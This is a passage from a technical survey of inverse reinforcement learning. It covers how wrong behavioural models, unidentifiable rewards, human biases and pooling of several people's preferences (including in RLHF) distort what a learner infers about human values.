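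The two analyses also start from different sets of candidate rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the data best. They admit this is a strong assumption, but consider ambiguity, where several rewards fit equally well, a separate problem from misspecification. Skalse and Abate object that the assumption is false in most real cases, and their own proofs use this ambiguity. If the learner in the loan example also had to infer how much the person values receiving and repaying money, many combinations of these values would fit her choice equally well, and some would be far from the truth.

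Skalse and Abate also object that strong log-concavity is an opaque condition that Hong and colleagues leave mostly unexamined. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that someone who relies on the bound when the condition fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it. Their results give good reason to expect better behavioural models to help when a designer has already narrowed the reward to a few well-identified weights. A nearly correct discount factor offers no such assurance when the reward has thousands of free parameters.

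### Irrational behaviour can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that some biased behaviour reveals more about a person's reward than perfectly rational behaviour does, provided the learner models the bias correctly. They simulated biases by changing parts of the Bellman update, the calculation that gives each state the value of its best action, counting the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state.

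| Part of the calculation | Change | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best action | Mix in worse actions according to β | Random mistakes |
| Transition probabilities | Exaggerate or flatten them | Too much or too little faith in one's control over chance |
| Transition probabilities | Shift them towards good or bad outcomes | Optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards | Compress large ones and change the weight of losses | Loss aversion |
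| Adding rewards over time | Use the highest reward instead of the sum | Caring only about the most intense moment |
| Discounting | Lower the discount factor, shorten the planning horizon or discount hyperbolically | Short-sightedness |

One experiment used exact Bayesian inference in 20 random environments with 10 states each and 64 candidate rewards. With 30 recorded steps, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that let the learner identify the reward better than it could from optimal behaviour. Optimism, at its best setting, helped most. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

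A simulated driving task shows why a bias can help a learner infer the reward. A car had to merge into traffic, and the learner considered four possible rewards with different weights on speed and other goals. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward she had, so the learner gained only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. The learner gained 0.70 units from three-step drivers. Their behaviour differed depending on their reward, which is also why the random mistakes in the earlier example of coffee, tea and water were informative.

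The benefit disappears if the learner uses the wrong model. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a learner that assumed Boltzmann rationality whatever the person's real bias was. They scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. Assuming Boltzmann rationality sometimes led to a higher loss than ignoring the data. With 64 equally likely candidates, a learner with no data has a log loss of 4.16, while one that has become confident in the wrong reward and gives the true one a probability of 0.1% has a log loss of 6.91. Using the wrong model also increased the loss by much more than the loss differed between biases when the learner modelled them correctly.

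In one gridworld, a simulated person who planned only a few steps ahead went to a small nearby reward because a larger one lay beyond her planning horizon. The learner used a Boltzmann model of her behaviour, under which she had considered both rewards, so it inferred that the nearby one couldn't be much smaller than the distant one.

A roughly correct model often avoided most of this damage. A learner given the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one using the Boltzmann assumption. A learner also did better if its model correctly treated the person as short-sighted but confused a short planning horizon with a low discount factor. In the prize example, a learner that accounts for the person's impatience and assumes a discount factor of 0.95 infers a value of 1.67, which is still too low but closer to the true value than 1.11.

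This seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's theorem about small errors in the discount factor. However, the random environments had only three unknown rewards with four possible values each, so most of the troublesome pairs in the theorem couldn't occur. Chan and colleagues also used only simulated people. They suggest people could be trained to act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but haven't tried it.

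### Options the person never had

A behavioural model also includes an assumption about which options the person was choosing from. In the study by Freedman and colleagues described earlier, the harm from a wrong assumption depended on how the robot's list of options differed from the person's real one, and on whether the person could choose the best option on either list.

The researchers simulated 24 cases of each kind on 20 by 20 grids with a goal and patches of lava. The next table shows the regret relative to a robot with the correct list. A negative number means the mistake happened to help.

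| Robot's list compared with hers | Best option available to her? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options she lacked | No | 0.23 |
| Does both | No | 2.06 |

If the person would make the same choice from either list, the reward that a robot with list X loses when her real list is Y equals the reward that a robot with list Y gains when her real list is X. This is why the first two rows are exact opposites. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if both situations are equally likely, though the mistakes still matter in individual cases.

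The last row has a high mean because of a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In one example, the person could choose only between two poor paths and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot didn't know about the other path and compared her choice with paths she couldn't have taken, all of which were shorter and crossed less lava. It concluded that she wanted a long path through as much lava as possible.

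To reduce this risk, the researchers suggest assuming that the person had many options. A longer list of options is more likely to contain the bad ones she rejected, which makes her choice look sensible. But it may also contain good options she never considered, as it did for the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, so she had to cross lava. The robot assumed she had also considered and rejected a path that avoided both the goal and the lava, and this one extra option led to a regret of 0.67. The lists in the main experiment were random, so the averages don't show how often each kind of mistake would occur with real people.

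### Inference without an optimal demonstrator

A learner can assume only a limit on how much reward people lose through mistakes, rather than model how they make them. Kim and colleagues take this approach, described earlier as a way to learn from less skilled demonstrators. It doesn't require anyone to act optimally or follow a particular formula.

In the prize example, suppose the person would endorse a discount factor of 0.99 on reflection, so her impatience is a mistake by her own standards. She takes the immediate reward of 1 and so loses 0.904v − 1, where v is the value of the prize. A learner that assumes she is optimal infers that v is at most 1.11, which excludes the true value of 2.87. A learner that allows her a loss of up to 1.6 infers that v is at most 2.87, so the true value remains possible. This second bound doesn't depend on whether she was impatient, distracted or misinformed.

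Kim and colleagues compare this with a maximum entropy method that gives each demonstrator her own β. That method tends to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, even if it is a common mistake. Like the ranking-based estimate, it can keep a fixed error in cases where Kim and colleagues' own bound is very small. Their bound depends on how closely a weighted average of the demonstrators' behaviour resembles optimal behaviour. For example, if the average frequencies of states and actions differ from the optimal ones by a total of 0.1, and the average limit on the demonstrators' losses, with the same weights, is 0.05, then the truly optimal policy is within 0.15 of the best possible return under every remaining reward, with rewards scaled to add up to 1. They report that experiments in a gridworld and in fine-tuning language models agreed with their theory.

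The learner still has to choose among the remaining rewards, which always include one that gives the same amount to every state and action. Besides correct limits, it needs the right transition probabilities and discount factor to calculate each person's loss.

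## Learning a person's biases together with their reward

A learner could try to infer both the behavioural model and the reward from the person's behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behaviour alone can't determine both, even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

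### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person's policy π into a reward function R, which describes what she wants, and a planner p, which describes how she decides. The planner turns any reward function into a policy, and it includes all her biases, false beliefs and lapses. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy if p(R) = π.

For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can output the same policy whatever reward function it receives. A learner therefore can't rule out any reward function without some assumption about the planner.

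Suppose that every evening a woman sets an alarm for six the next morning, and every morning she switches it off and goes back to sleep instead of going running. The table gives five explanations. Most people would choose the first, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate.

| How she decides | What she wants | What an assistant serving that reward would do at six |
|---|---|---|
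| Sensibly, but she overrates comfort when it is close at hand | A run more than extra sleep | Get her out of bed |
| She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for setting the alarm at night and for sleeping on in the morning, 0 for anything else | Let her sleep |
| She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for those same two actions, 0 for anything else | Get her out of bed |
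| She does the same things whatever she wants | 0 for everything | Nothing in particular |
| She does what the first planner would do for someone with the opposite reward | Extra sleep more than a run | Keep her in bed |

All five predict exactly the same behaviour, so watching her for another month won't distinguish between them. Moving her to a new environment can reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it won't help here because each planner can also specify what she does in the new environment.

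*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post about the theorem, compares the explanations to two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data will change the theories' relative probability. A physicist who only wants predictions can use either theory, but an assistant has to choose between the explanations because they differ on whether it should wake her.

The possible loss is large because, whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result, which Everitt et al. proved in 2017. Suppose there are two options, one worth 1 and the other −1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it always picks the same one, it may lose 2. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 on average whichever option is better, and no other policy guarantees a smaller average loss.

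### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The degenerate explanations look contrived, so one might expect a preference for simple explanations to remove them. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take a program for any compatible pair and add the short instruction "apply the planner to the reward". The result is a program for the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
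2. Take a program for the policy and add a different short instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest". The result is a program for a degenerate pair.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

The last explanation in the table has only two more minus signs than the first, so we can't use simplicity to tell a reward function from its opposite.

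Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible explanation has to state how strong each bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner would have to include such details. People also disagree, both between and within cultures, about which choices are rational, and a person may change her mind after hearing an argument. Any particular way of dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes therefore seems to add information that the behaviour doesn't contain.

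A small difference in complexity would matter a great deal, because a standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit in its program. If the sensible explanation needed 100 bits more than a degenerate one, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less probable, and no observation could change that ratio.

### Objections to the theorem

How simple an explanation is depends on the programming language used to write it, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that the short instructions in their argument be short in the chosen language, but they acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

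In the reviews that NeurIPS (2018) published, one reviewer objected that the submitted paper hadn't justified its assumption about the complexity of the sensible explanation and set no upper limit on the constants behind phrases like "about as simple". The reviewer found the justification convincing after the researchers replied, but still thought that the result about regret added little to Everitt's. Another reviewer complained that the paper contained no human data, and argued that existing methods perform well enough without a guarantee of recovering the true reward. That argument is a fair defence of IRL for imitation, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the woman with the alarm values.

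Other definitions of simplicity don't avoid the problem. Counting a program's running time as well as its length barely affects the indifferent explanation, because that explanation takes about as long to run as the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But a learner could then treat the woman as indifferent in some situations and perfectly rational in the others, and adjust the division until the planner and the reward were equally complex.

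Looking inside a person's head might provide evidence missing from their behaviour. In an example from the paper, Alice holds a full house at poker, and Bob can beat her only if he has the other two tens. He has been betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that he probably doesn't have the tens, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he does. If her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards and calls when those chances are good, she wants the money. But an observer must first know which part of her brain represents the cards, which is itself a hard problem.

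Leike and colleagues start from the intuition that since most people learn what others want, a machine with enough labelled examples should be able to as well. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people often reach similar judgements about each other's wants and mistakes. They conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observation, which they call normative assumptions. A learner can pick up some of these from a label such as "she wanted to get up", provided it trusts the person who wrote the label.

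### Assumptions that rule out the bad explanations

If the learner assumes that the woman with the alarm is close to rational, it can reject the explanations in which she seeks the lowest reward or ignores rewards altogether, as well as the mirror image of the sensible explanation. But it can't reject the explanation in which she gets a reward for doing exactly what she does, because that would make her perfectly rational. To reject that one, the learner must also assume something about the reward, for instance that she values running and sleep but not setting alarms.

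The learner might also know her reward in some other task. If she badly wants to catch a morning train and still sleeps through it, the learner has evidence that she overrates comfort in the morning. This helps the learner infer her reward for running only if she decides in the same way on both occasions.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) formalise these ideas in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They first assume that a person plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. They consider this a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks, but it still doesn't rule out a planner that minimises the opposite reward. They therefore also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the learner knows her reward in some tasks.

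### Temptation and false beliefs

One way to restrict the planner is to list the biases it may contain. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for random mistakes, false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its value, where a larger k means more impatience.

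Suppose k = 1 and a person values donuts at 5 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 8. At first, the donut shop is three steps away and the café is five. The donuts are worth 5/4 = 1.25 to her and the meal 8/6 = 1.33, so she sets off for the café. Her route passes the donut shop. At its door, the donuts are worth 5 and the meal, still two steps away, is worth only 8/3 = 2.67, so she goes into the donut shop instead.

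Evans and colleagues call a person naive if she doesn't foresee this change of mind, and sophisticated if she does. A sophisticated person might take a longer route to the café to avoid the donut shop. A learner can infer something about her reward from either kind of behaviour. If it knows that the naive person in the example values donuts at 5, and that k is 1, it can infer that the meal is worth between 7.5 and 15. If the meal were worth less to her, she would have planned to eat donuts from the start, and if it were worth more, she would have walked past them.

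The researchers' program considered many combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of person, and used Bayesian inference to find which ones explained a few short walks. In one test, the walker ate at the donut shop twice and reached the café once, by a detour. The program estimated a 59% probability that the walker preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the walker preferred donuts and could explain the detour only as noise.

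To check these inferences, the researchers asked people to make the same judgements. Of 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this is compatible with an even split. In the other experiments, people's answers were closer to the program's inferences. A group of 120 people who already had evidence that the walker liked the café rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Another 71 people without such evidence wrote their own explanations. Like the program, they favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation, suggesting, for example, that the walker didn't know about a nearer donut shop.

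Agreement with human judges suggests that the program shares some of the assumptions people make about each other. It doesn't show that those assumptions are true, and Evans and colleagues call for testing against other standards.

### Mistaken ideas about the controls

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) consider people who plan well but misunderstand what their actions do. Suppose someone steering a robot repeatedly presses a button marked "left" that actually moves it down. She may want the robot to go left and trust the label, or want it to go down and know the label is wrong. A standard learner assumes she knows what the buttons do, so it infers that she wants the robot to go down.

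Reddy and colleagues distinguish the two possibilities by first watching her in tasks with known goals. If she presses "left" when her goal is on the left, she evidently trusts the label. Their algorithm searches for the beliefs about transitions that make her recorded actions most probable, assuming she follows the causal entropy model under those beliefs. It then uses those beliefs to infer her reward in new tasks.

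One training task isn't enough to learn what a person believes her actions do. If she always heads for the same target, the algorithm can explain anything she does by assuming she believes every action leads straight there. Training on several targets rules out this explanation, because the same action can't lead straight to all of them. Another remedy is to assume that she may confuse which action has which result, but expects only results that some action could really produce.

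The researchers tested reward inference on a simulated user with scrambled controls in a 7 by 7 grid. They judged each learned reward by how much true reward a policy earned when optimising it. Standard IRL failed, while their method recovered accurate rewards. A method that estimated the reward and the beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than theirs. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since the researchers' method used tasks with known goals, which supplied information that the simultaneous method lacked.

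The researchers then studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The players' actions made more sense for a slower version of the game than for the real one. The researchers used the slower version to work out where each player was trying to go, and had the computer choose actions that would take the craft there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both).

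This is indirect evidence about what the players believed, because nobody could measure their beliefs directly. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30%, which might have made landing easier even if the inferred beliefs were wrong. The study with people didn't test reward inference, because the algorithm already had the game's reward function.

### Learning the whole planner

Both of these methods need a researcher to decide in advance what kinds of mistakes people make. Shah and colleagues point out that this can easily go wrong. For example, a student might start a paper a month before the deadline, expect it to take two weeks, and still miss the deadline. If the learning algorithm allows for impatience but not for poor estimates of time, it may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

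They tried to learn the planner from data instead. Their planner is a neural network that takes a description of the environment and a reward function, carries out an approximate version of the Bellman update many times, and outputs a policy. They compared two ways of using it:

- When the learner knows the rewards in some tasks, it trains the network on those tasks until the network reproduces the person's behaviour. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards in the other tasks until the predicted behaviour matches.
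- When it knows no rewards, it starts with a network that plans approximately rationally. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

The simulated people in the navigation tasks had different biases. Some gave in to temptation, some planned around it, some overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would go as intended, and some looked only a few steps ahead.

Learning the planner could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this worsened the inferred rewards much more than learning the biases improved them, even when the learner knew some of the rewards. An exact model with a slightly wrong assumption about the person therefore worked better. The method that started from rational planning handled different kinds of people better, but the network's inaccuracy again outweighed the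 benefit.

Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, learners need a mixture of flexible methods and knowledge of real human biases. They expect their algorithms to improve as neural planners do. A better network would remove the errors in planning, but the algorithms would still assume that people plan the same way across tasks.

### The same problem in economics

Economists have their own methods, called dynamic discrete choice models, for inferring what people want from a series of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review both fields and find that they use very similar mathematics. Economists typically assume that people choose optimally but respond to some things that the data doesn't record. If these hidden influences follow an extreme value distribution, the choices follow the same exponential formula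 that IRL uses. The economist's model then treats a choice that looks like a mistake in IRL as a good decision made for an unrecorded reason.

Economists want the preferences themselves because they use them to predict the effects of new policies. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had a very high tax on new cars. The rate had hardly varied, so past data gave little evidence about the effects of a lower tax. The researchers therefore estimated car owners' preferences and simulated their choices under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

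Rawat and Rust name identifiability as a basic challenge for both fields. The problem becomes harder if the discount factor and the person's beliefs are also unknown. Suppose a driver can buy a car service that costs her 1 and makes a breakdown next year less likely. The service is worth γqL − 1 to her, where γ is her discount factor, q is how much she thinks it reduces the chance of a breakdown, and L is how bad a breakdown would be. If she buys it 88% of the time, the exponential formula gives γqL = 3. With γ = 0.9, L could be 33 if q is 10%, or 6.7 if q is 50%. Both values of L would be higher if she discounted more steeply.

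To get a single answer, economists usually impose four kinds of restriction:

- They assume the distribution of the hidden influences, including its spread. In the example, this is what turns 88% into a value of 2 for the service.
- They set the reward of one option to zero in every state, here the option of not buying.
- They assume that people's beliefs match the actual frequencies, so that breakdown records reveal q.
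- They choose the discount factor in advance, or look for something that changes only the future consequences of a decision and not its immediate reward. If the service prevented a breakdown in two years instead of one, and she bought it 84.6% of the time, then γ²qL would be 2.7. Dividing 2.7 by 3 gives γ = 0.9.

If the records show that q is 10%, the economist concludes that L is 33. But if the driver believes that q is 50%, that estimate is five times too high. Setting one option's reward to zero can also cause errors. It picks one of the many reward functions that differ by potential shaping, and these can imply different choices after a policy changes what each action leads to.

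### People who are still learning

Some mistakes disappear with experience. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, 2026) study an observer watching someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a new user of a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They prove what the observer can infer under two assumptions about her.

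The weaker assumption is that her average loss per choice, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero. The observer can then learn what is best for her by predicting that she will repeat her last choice. If she loses at most 100 in total over 10,000 films, recommendations based on this rule lose at most 101. But no method can guarantee recovering the reward function. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 to her. She may soon watch only thrillers, whether comedies are worth 0 or 0.5 to her, and the observer then can't tell from her choices which value is correct.

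The stronger assumption is that she follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β, using estimates of her own reward that gradually become accurate. She then keeps watching some comedies, and the observer can infer her reward from how often she has chosen each genre. Suppose thrillers are worth 1 more than comedies and β = 1, so that she eventually chooses thrillers 73% of the time. If she chooses five of each among her first ten films and thrillers 73% of the time after that, the inferred difference is about 0.89 after 100 films and 0.99 after 1,000, because her early mistakes make up a shrinking share of her choices.

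Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend both results to tasks with many states, where the observer learns little about states that the person rarely visits. They leave open whether an observer can also keep the total divergence between the predicted and the true Boltzmann policies small. Their mathematical guarantees depend on the assumption that the person's opinions end up correct.

### Foresight that changes with the situation

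How far ahead people plan can vary from moment to moment, for instance when they are short of time. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built this variation into adversarial IRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. Adversarial IRL trains one network to imitate a person while another learns to tell the imitation from the real behaviour. The standard version assumes that people take all future rewards into account.

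The new method learns one reward function and several policies that share it. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and uses a rough learned estimate of the rewards after that. The researchers then freeze the policies and train another network, the router, to set each policy's weight in each state. If the short-sighted policy best predicts people's actions when a car is close, the router gives it more weight in those states.

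The researchers fitted the method to recordings of two computer tasks. In one, 52 people had 30 seconds to cross a road. In the other, 47 people drove along a three-lane highway and tried to overtake every car. The policies had planning horizons of two to ten steps in the first task and 2.4 to 4.8 seconds in the second. The researchers set aside 8 of the 40 road maps and 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios for testing.

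| Task | Actions predicted correctly by standard adversarial IRL | With state-dependent foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 54.9% | 64.7% |
| Overtaking on the highway | 62.9% | 71.8% |

When the researchers let the policies act by themselves, the policies' behaviour also resembled the participants' more closely. A combination of several policies is more flexible than a single one, so better prediction doesn't prove that people's foresight varies in this way. The researchers' separate evidence is that one measure of planning depth correlated with how anxious participants said they were in questionnaires, and another with how impulsively they said they acted.

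None of these tests shows that the learned reward is right. The learned reward was consistent with the one the standard method had learned, so the better predictions apparently came from the model of planning. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that another planner with a different reward could predict the same actions equally well. The games' scoring rules can't confirm the learned reward either, because a participant may also have cared about things that earned no points, such as finishing the experiment quickly.

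## Differences between people

A learner with the right features and behavioural model can still infer a reward that describes nobody if it fits one reward function to several people, as Ziebart and colleagues did with 25 taxi drivers. This pooled reward draws on more data than any one person provides, but it is everyone's true reward only if they all want the same things to the same degree.

### One reward for two people

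Suppose two people share a car. On each trip they can take a coastal road or an inland road, and the roads are otherwise alike. The first person gives the coast a weight of +2 and the second gives it −2, and both choose according to the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. The first takes the coastal road 88.1% of the time and the second 11.9%. If they drive equally often, the coastal road accounts for half of all trips, and the only weight that predicts this is 0. A navigation app using this pooled reward rates the roads equally, so it may send each driver along the one they dislike.

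The app has mistaken disagreement for indecision. Noting who was driving would expose the mistake, because each driver's own choices are quite consistent.

Pooling also distorts the weights when people share a preference but differ in its strength. If the two drivers give the coast weights of 3 and 1, they take the coastal road 95.3% and 73.1% of the time. The average is 84.2%, which corresponds to a weight of about 1.67, not the mean of 2. The pooled weight is closer to the weaker preference because pooling averages how often people choose the coast, and the driver with a weight of 3 already chooses it so often that an even stronger preference could hardly raise the frequency.

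The pooled weight also depends on the choices people face. If the difference in coast between the roads were a tenth as large, the weight would tend to 2.00, and if it were three times as large, the weight would tend to 1.24. A pooled reward fitted to short trips would therefore overestimate how often these drivers take the coast on long ones, even though neither driver's preferences have changed. The weight depends on who supplies the data as well. If the driver with the stronger preference makes 90% of the trips, it rises from the original 1.67 to 2.59.

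### Pooled comparisons and the Borda count

Chatbot developers pool many people's preferences when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a learner fits one utility function to all their answers, and developers train the chatbot to maximise that function. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but isn't in the learner's input, such as who is answering.

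A utility function learned from different people's choices between pairs of options provably ranks the options by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a person prefers it to another option. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a learner that can give each option any utility.

The reason is similar to the matching of feature totals in IRL. The learner predicts that people prefer option a to option b with probability σ(u(a) − u(b)). At the best fit, the number of comparisons that each option should win according to the model equals the number it really wins. Raising an option's utility raises its predicted wins against every rival, so the options that win more comparisons must have higher utilities. (A small penalty that keeps the utilities finite doesn't change the order.)

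Suppose 60% of a group rank curry first, pizza second and salad third, while the other 40% rank pizza first, salad second and curry third. Each row of the table gives the share of people who prefer that dish to the others.

| Dish | Preferred to curry | Preferred to pizza | Preferred to salad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curry | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Pizza | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Salad | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

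The fitted model gives pizza the highest utility, even though most people prefer curry to both pizza and salad. It predicts that only 42% of people prefer curry to pizza, when the true figure is 60%. If the developer removed salad, which nobody ranks first, curry would get the highest utility.

People can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the curry lovers claimed to like salad more than pizza, pizza's average would fall to 40% and salad's would rise to 50%, so curry would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the people who give feedback on chatbots have the same incentive to misreport.

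The Borda count also depends only on how people rank the options, so it ignores how strongly they prefer one to another. In an example from the paper, a chatbot helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, information about the grant is worth 20 to each low-income student and 0 to everyone else, and essay advice is worth 2 to everyone. The grant information is then worth 4 on average and the essay advice 2, but 80% of comparisons favour the essay advice.

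If low-income students valued the information at 3 instead of 20, its average value would be 0.6, but every comparison would have the same result. An algorithm given only the comparisons can't distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this limit in general for people who always choose the option they prefer.

Average utility also has problems. It requires a common scale for different people's rewards, which their behaviour doesn't provide, and it gives the most influence to those with the most extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous. The two rankings agree if hidden context affects every option's utility in the same random way, for instance by adding independent normal noise with the same spread. In the grant example, hidden context affects one option far more than the other.

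The theorem doesn't apply exactly to a reward built from a few features, because such a reward can't give every option its own utility. But pooled weights can still underrepresent strong preferences, as they did for the two drivers with weights of 3 and 1.

### How much separate rewards improve predictions

*Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares separate and pooled rewards for 100 vehicles on US Highway 101 in California. The researchers cut each vehicle's drive of 50 to 70 seconds into 50 five-second pieces. For each vehicle, they fitted a separate reward to 35 pieces and tested it on the other 15. They used 150 pieces from 20 vehicles for the pooled reward.

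The table gives the average error on the test pieces, with and without a feature for how much a driver makes others brake. The error is the distance from the driver's real final position to the closest of the model's three most likely paths.

| Reward | With the braking feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each driver | 2.07 m | 2.20 m |
| Pooled | 2.68 m | 3.41 m |

Separate rewards gave an error about 23% lower than the pooled reward did (p < 0.001). Assuming that every car kept a constant velocity gave an error of 4.99 m, so the pooled reward achieved about four fifths of the improvement over that assumption that separate rewards did. The constant-velocity method was at a disadvantage, however, because it gave only one guess instead of three.

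Leaving out the braking feature hurt the pooled reward much more than the separate ones. One plausible explanation is that a separate reward can compensate for the missing feature by adjusting its other weights to suit one driver's situation, while a pooled reward must use the same adjustment for everybody. If so, the separate rewards predict well partly because their weights reflect each driver's circumstances, and those weights aren't necessarily closer to the driver's priorities than the pooled weights are.

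The test may exaggerate the benefit for another reason. Fifty five-second pieces can't fit into a 70-second drive without overlapping, so a driver's test pieces shared moments with the training pieces, and all of them came from the same minute or so of traffic. A reward fitted to the conditions of that minute would seem to capture the driver's own preferences even if the driver behaved quite differently the next day. The separate rewards were also more sensitive to errors in predicting nearby traffic. When the researchers replaced the recorded movements of other cars with forecasts, the separate rewards' error rose from 2.07 to 2.32 m, while the pooled reward's rose only from 2.68 to 2.72 m.

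Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of pooling two criteria, rather than two people, in language-model data. Half of the comparisons in their dataset were about which response was more helpful, and half were about which was less harmful. They trained models that predict a range of utilities for each response instead of a single number, then calculated the share of the variation in utility that was due to differences between responses. In one version, this share was 89% for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for both combined. A low share can therefore be a sign that developers have pooled people or criteria that disagree, although it doesn't show who wants what.

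The standard pooled utility function rated the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Ranking answers by a pessimistic estimate from the predicted range cut this share to 13.4%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Grouping similar demonstrations

A separate reward for each person leaves the learner with little data for each one. If several people want roughly the same thing, the learner can group them and fit one reward per group. Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, do this when nobody has labelled the demonstrations:

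1. Choose the number of groups, and give each group random reward weights and a share of the population.
2. For each demonstration, multiply each group's share by the probability that its reward gives to the recorded actions. Rescale the results to get the probability that the demonstration belongs to each group.
3. Refit every group's weights by IRL, counting each demonstration in proportion to its probability of belonging to that group. Update the groups' shares in the same way.
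4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.

Suppose two equally large groups currently have weights of +1 and −1 on the coast, and someone takes the coastal road on four of five trips. Each coastal trip is e (about 2.7) times as probable under the first weight, and each inland trip is e times as probable under the second. Together, the five trips are therefore e³, or about 20, times as probable under the first weight, so the person has a 95% probability of belonging to the first group.

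For a newcomer, the learner likewise averages the groups' rewards, weighted by these probabilities, which here gives 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, the policy that is best for this average also has the highest expected return given the uncertainty about the newcomer's group.

A designer rarely knows how many groups there are. In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, Choi and Kim use a Dirichlet process so that the designer doesn't have to choose a number. Under this prior, a demonstration joins an existing group with a probability proportional to the group's size, or starts a new one with a probability proportional to a constant α. If α = 1 and the existing groups have six and three demonstrations, the next demonstration has a 60% chance of joining the first group, a 30% chance of joining the second,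 and a 10% chance of starting a new one. The learner then adjusts these probabilities according to how well each reward explains the new demonstration.

Choi and Kim tested this in a highway simulation with three artificial drivers who had different rewards. The table shows the average regret of each method and the number of groups it found.

| Method | Regret | Groups found |
|---|---|---|
| A separate reward for every demonstration | 0.52 | – |
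| The earlier grouping method, up to three groups | 4.53 | 2.2 |
| The earlier grouping method, up to six groups | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Dirichlet process | 0.35 | 3.3 |

The earlier method did worst when it had the correct limit of three groups. It found only 2.2 groups on average, so it must have merged drivers with different goals in some runs, and its regret was almost nine times that of separate rewards. In a simpler grid world, neither grouping method did much better than separate rewards when there were few demonstrations per artificial person, because there was too little data to tell who belonged together.

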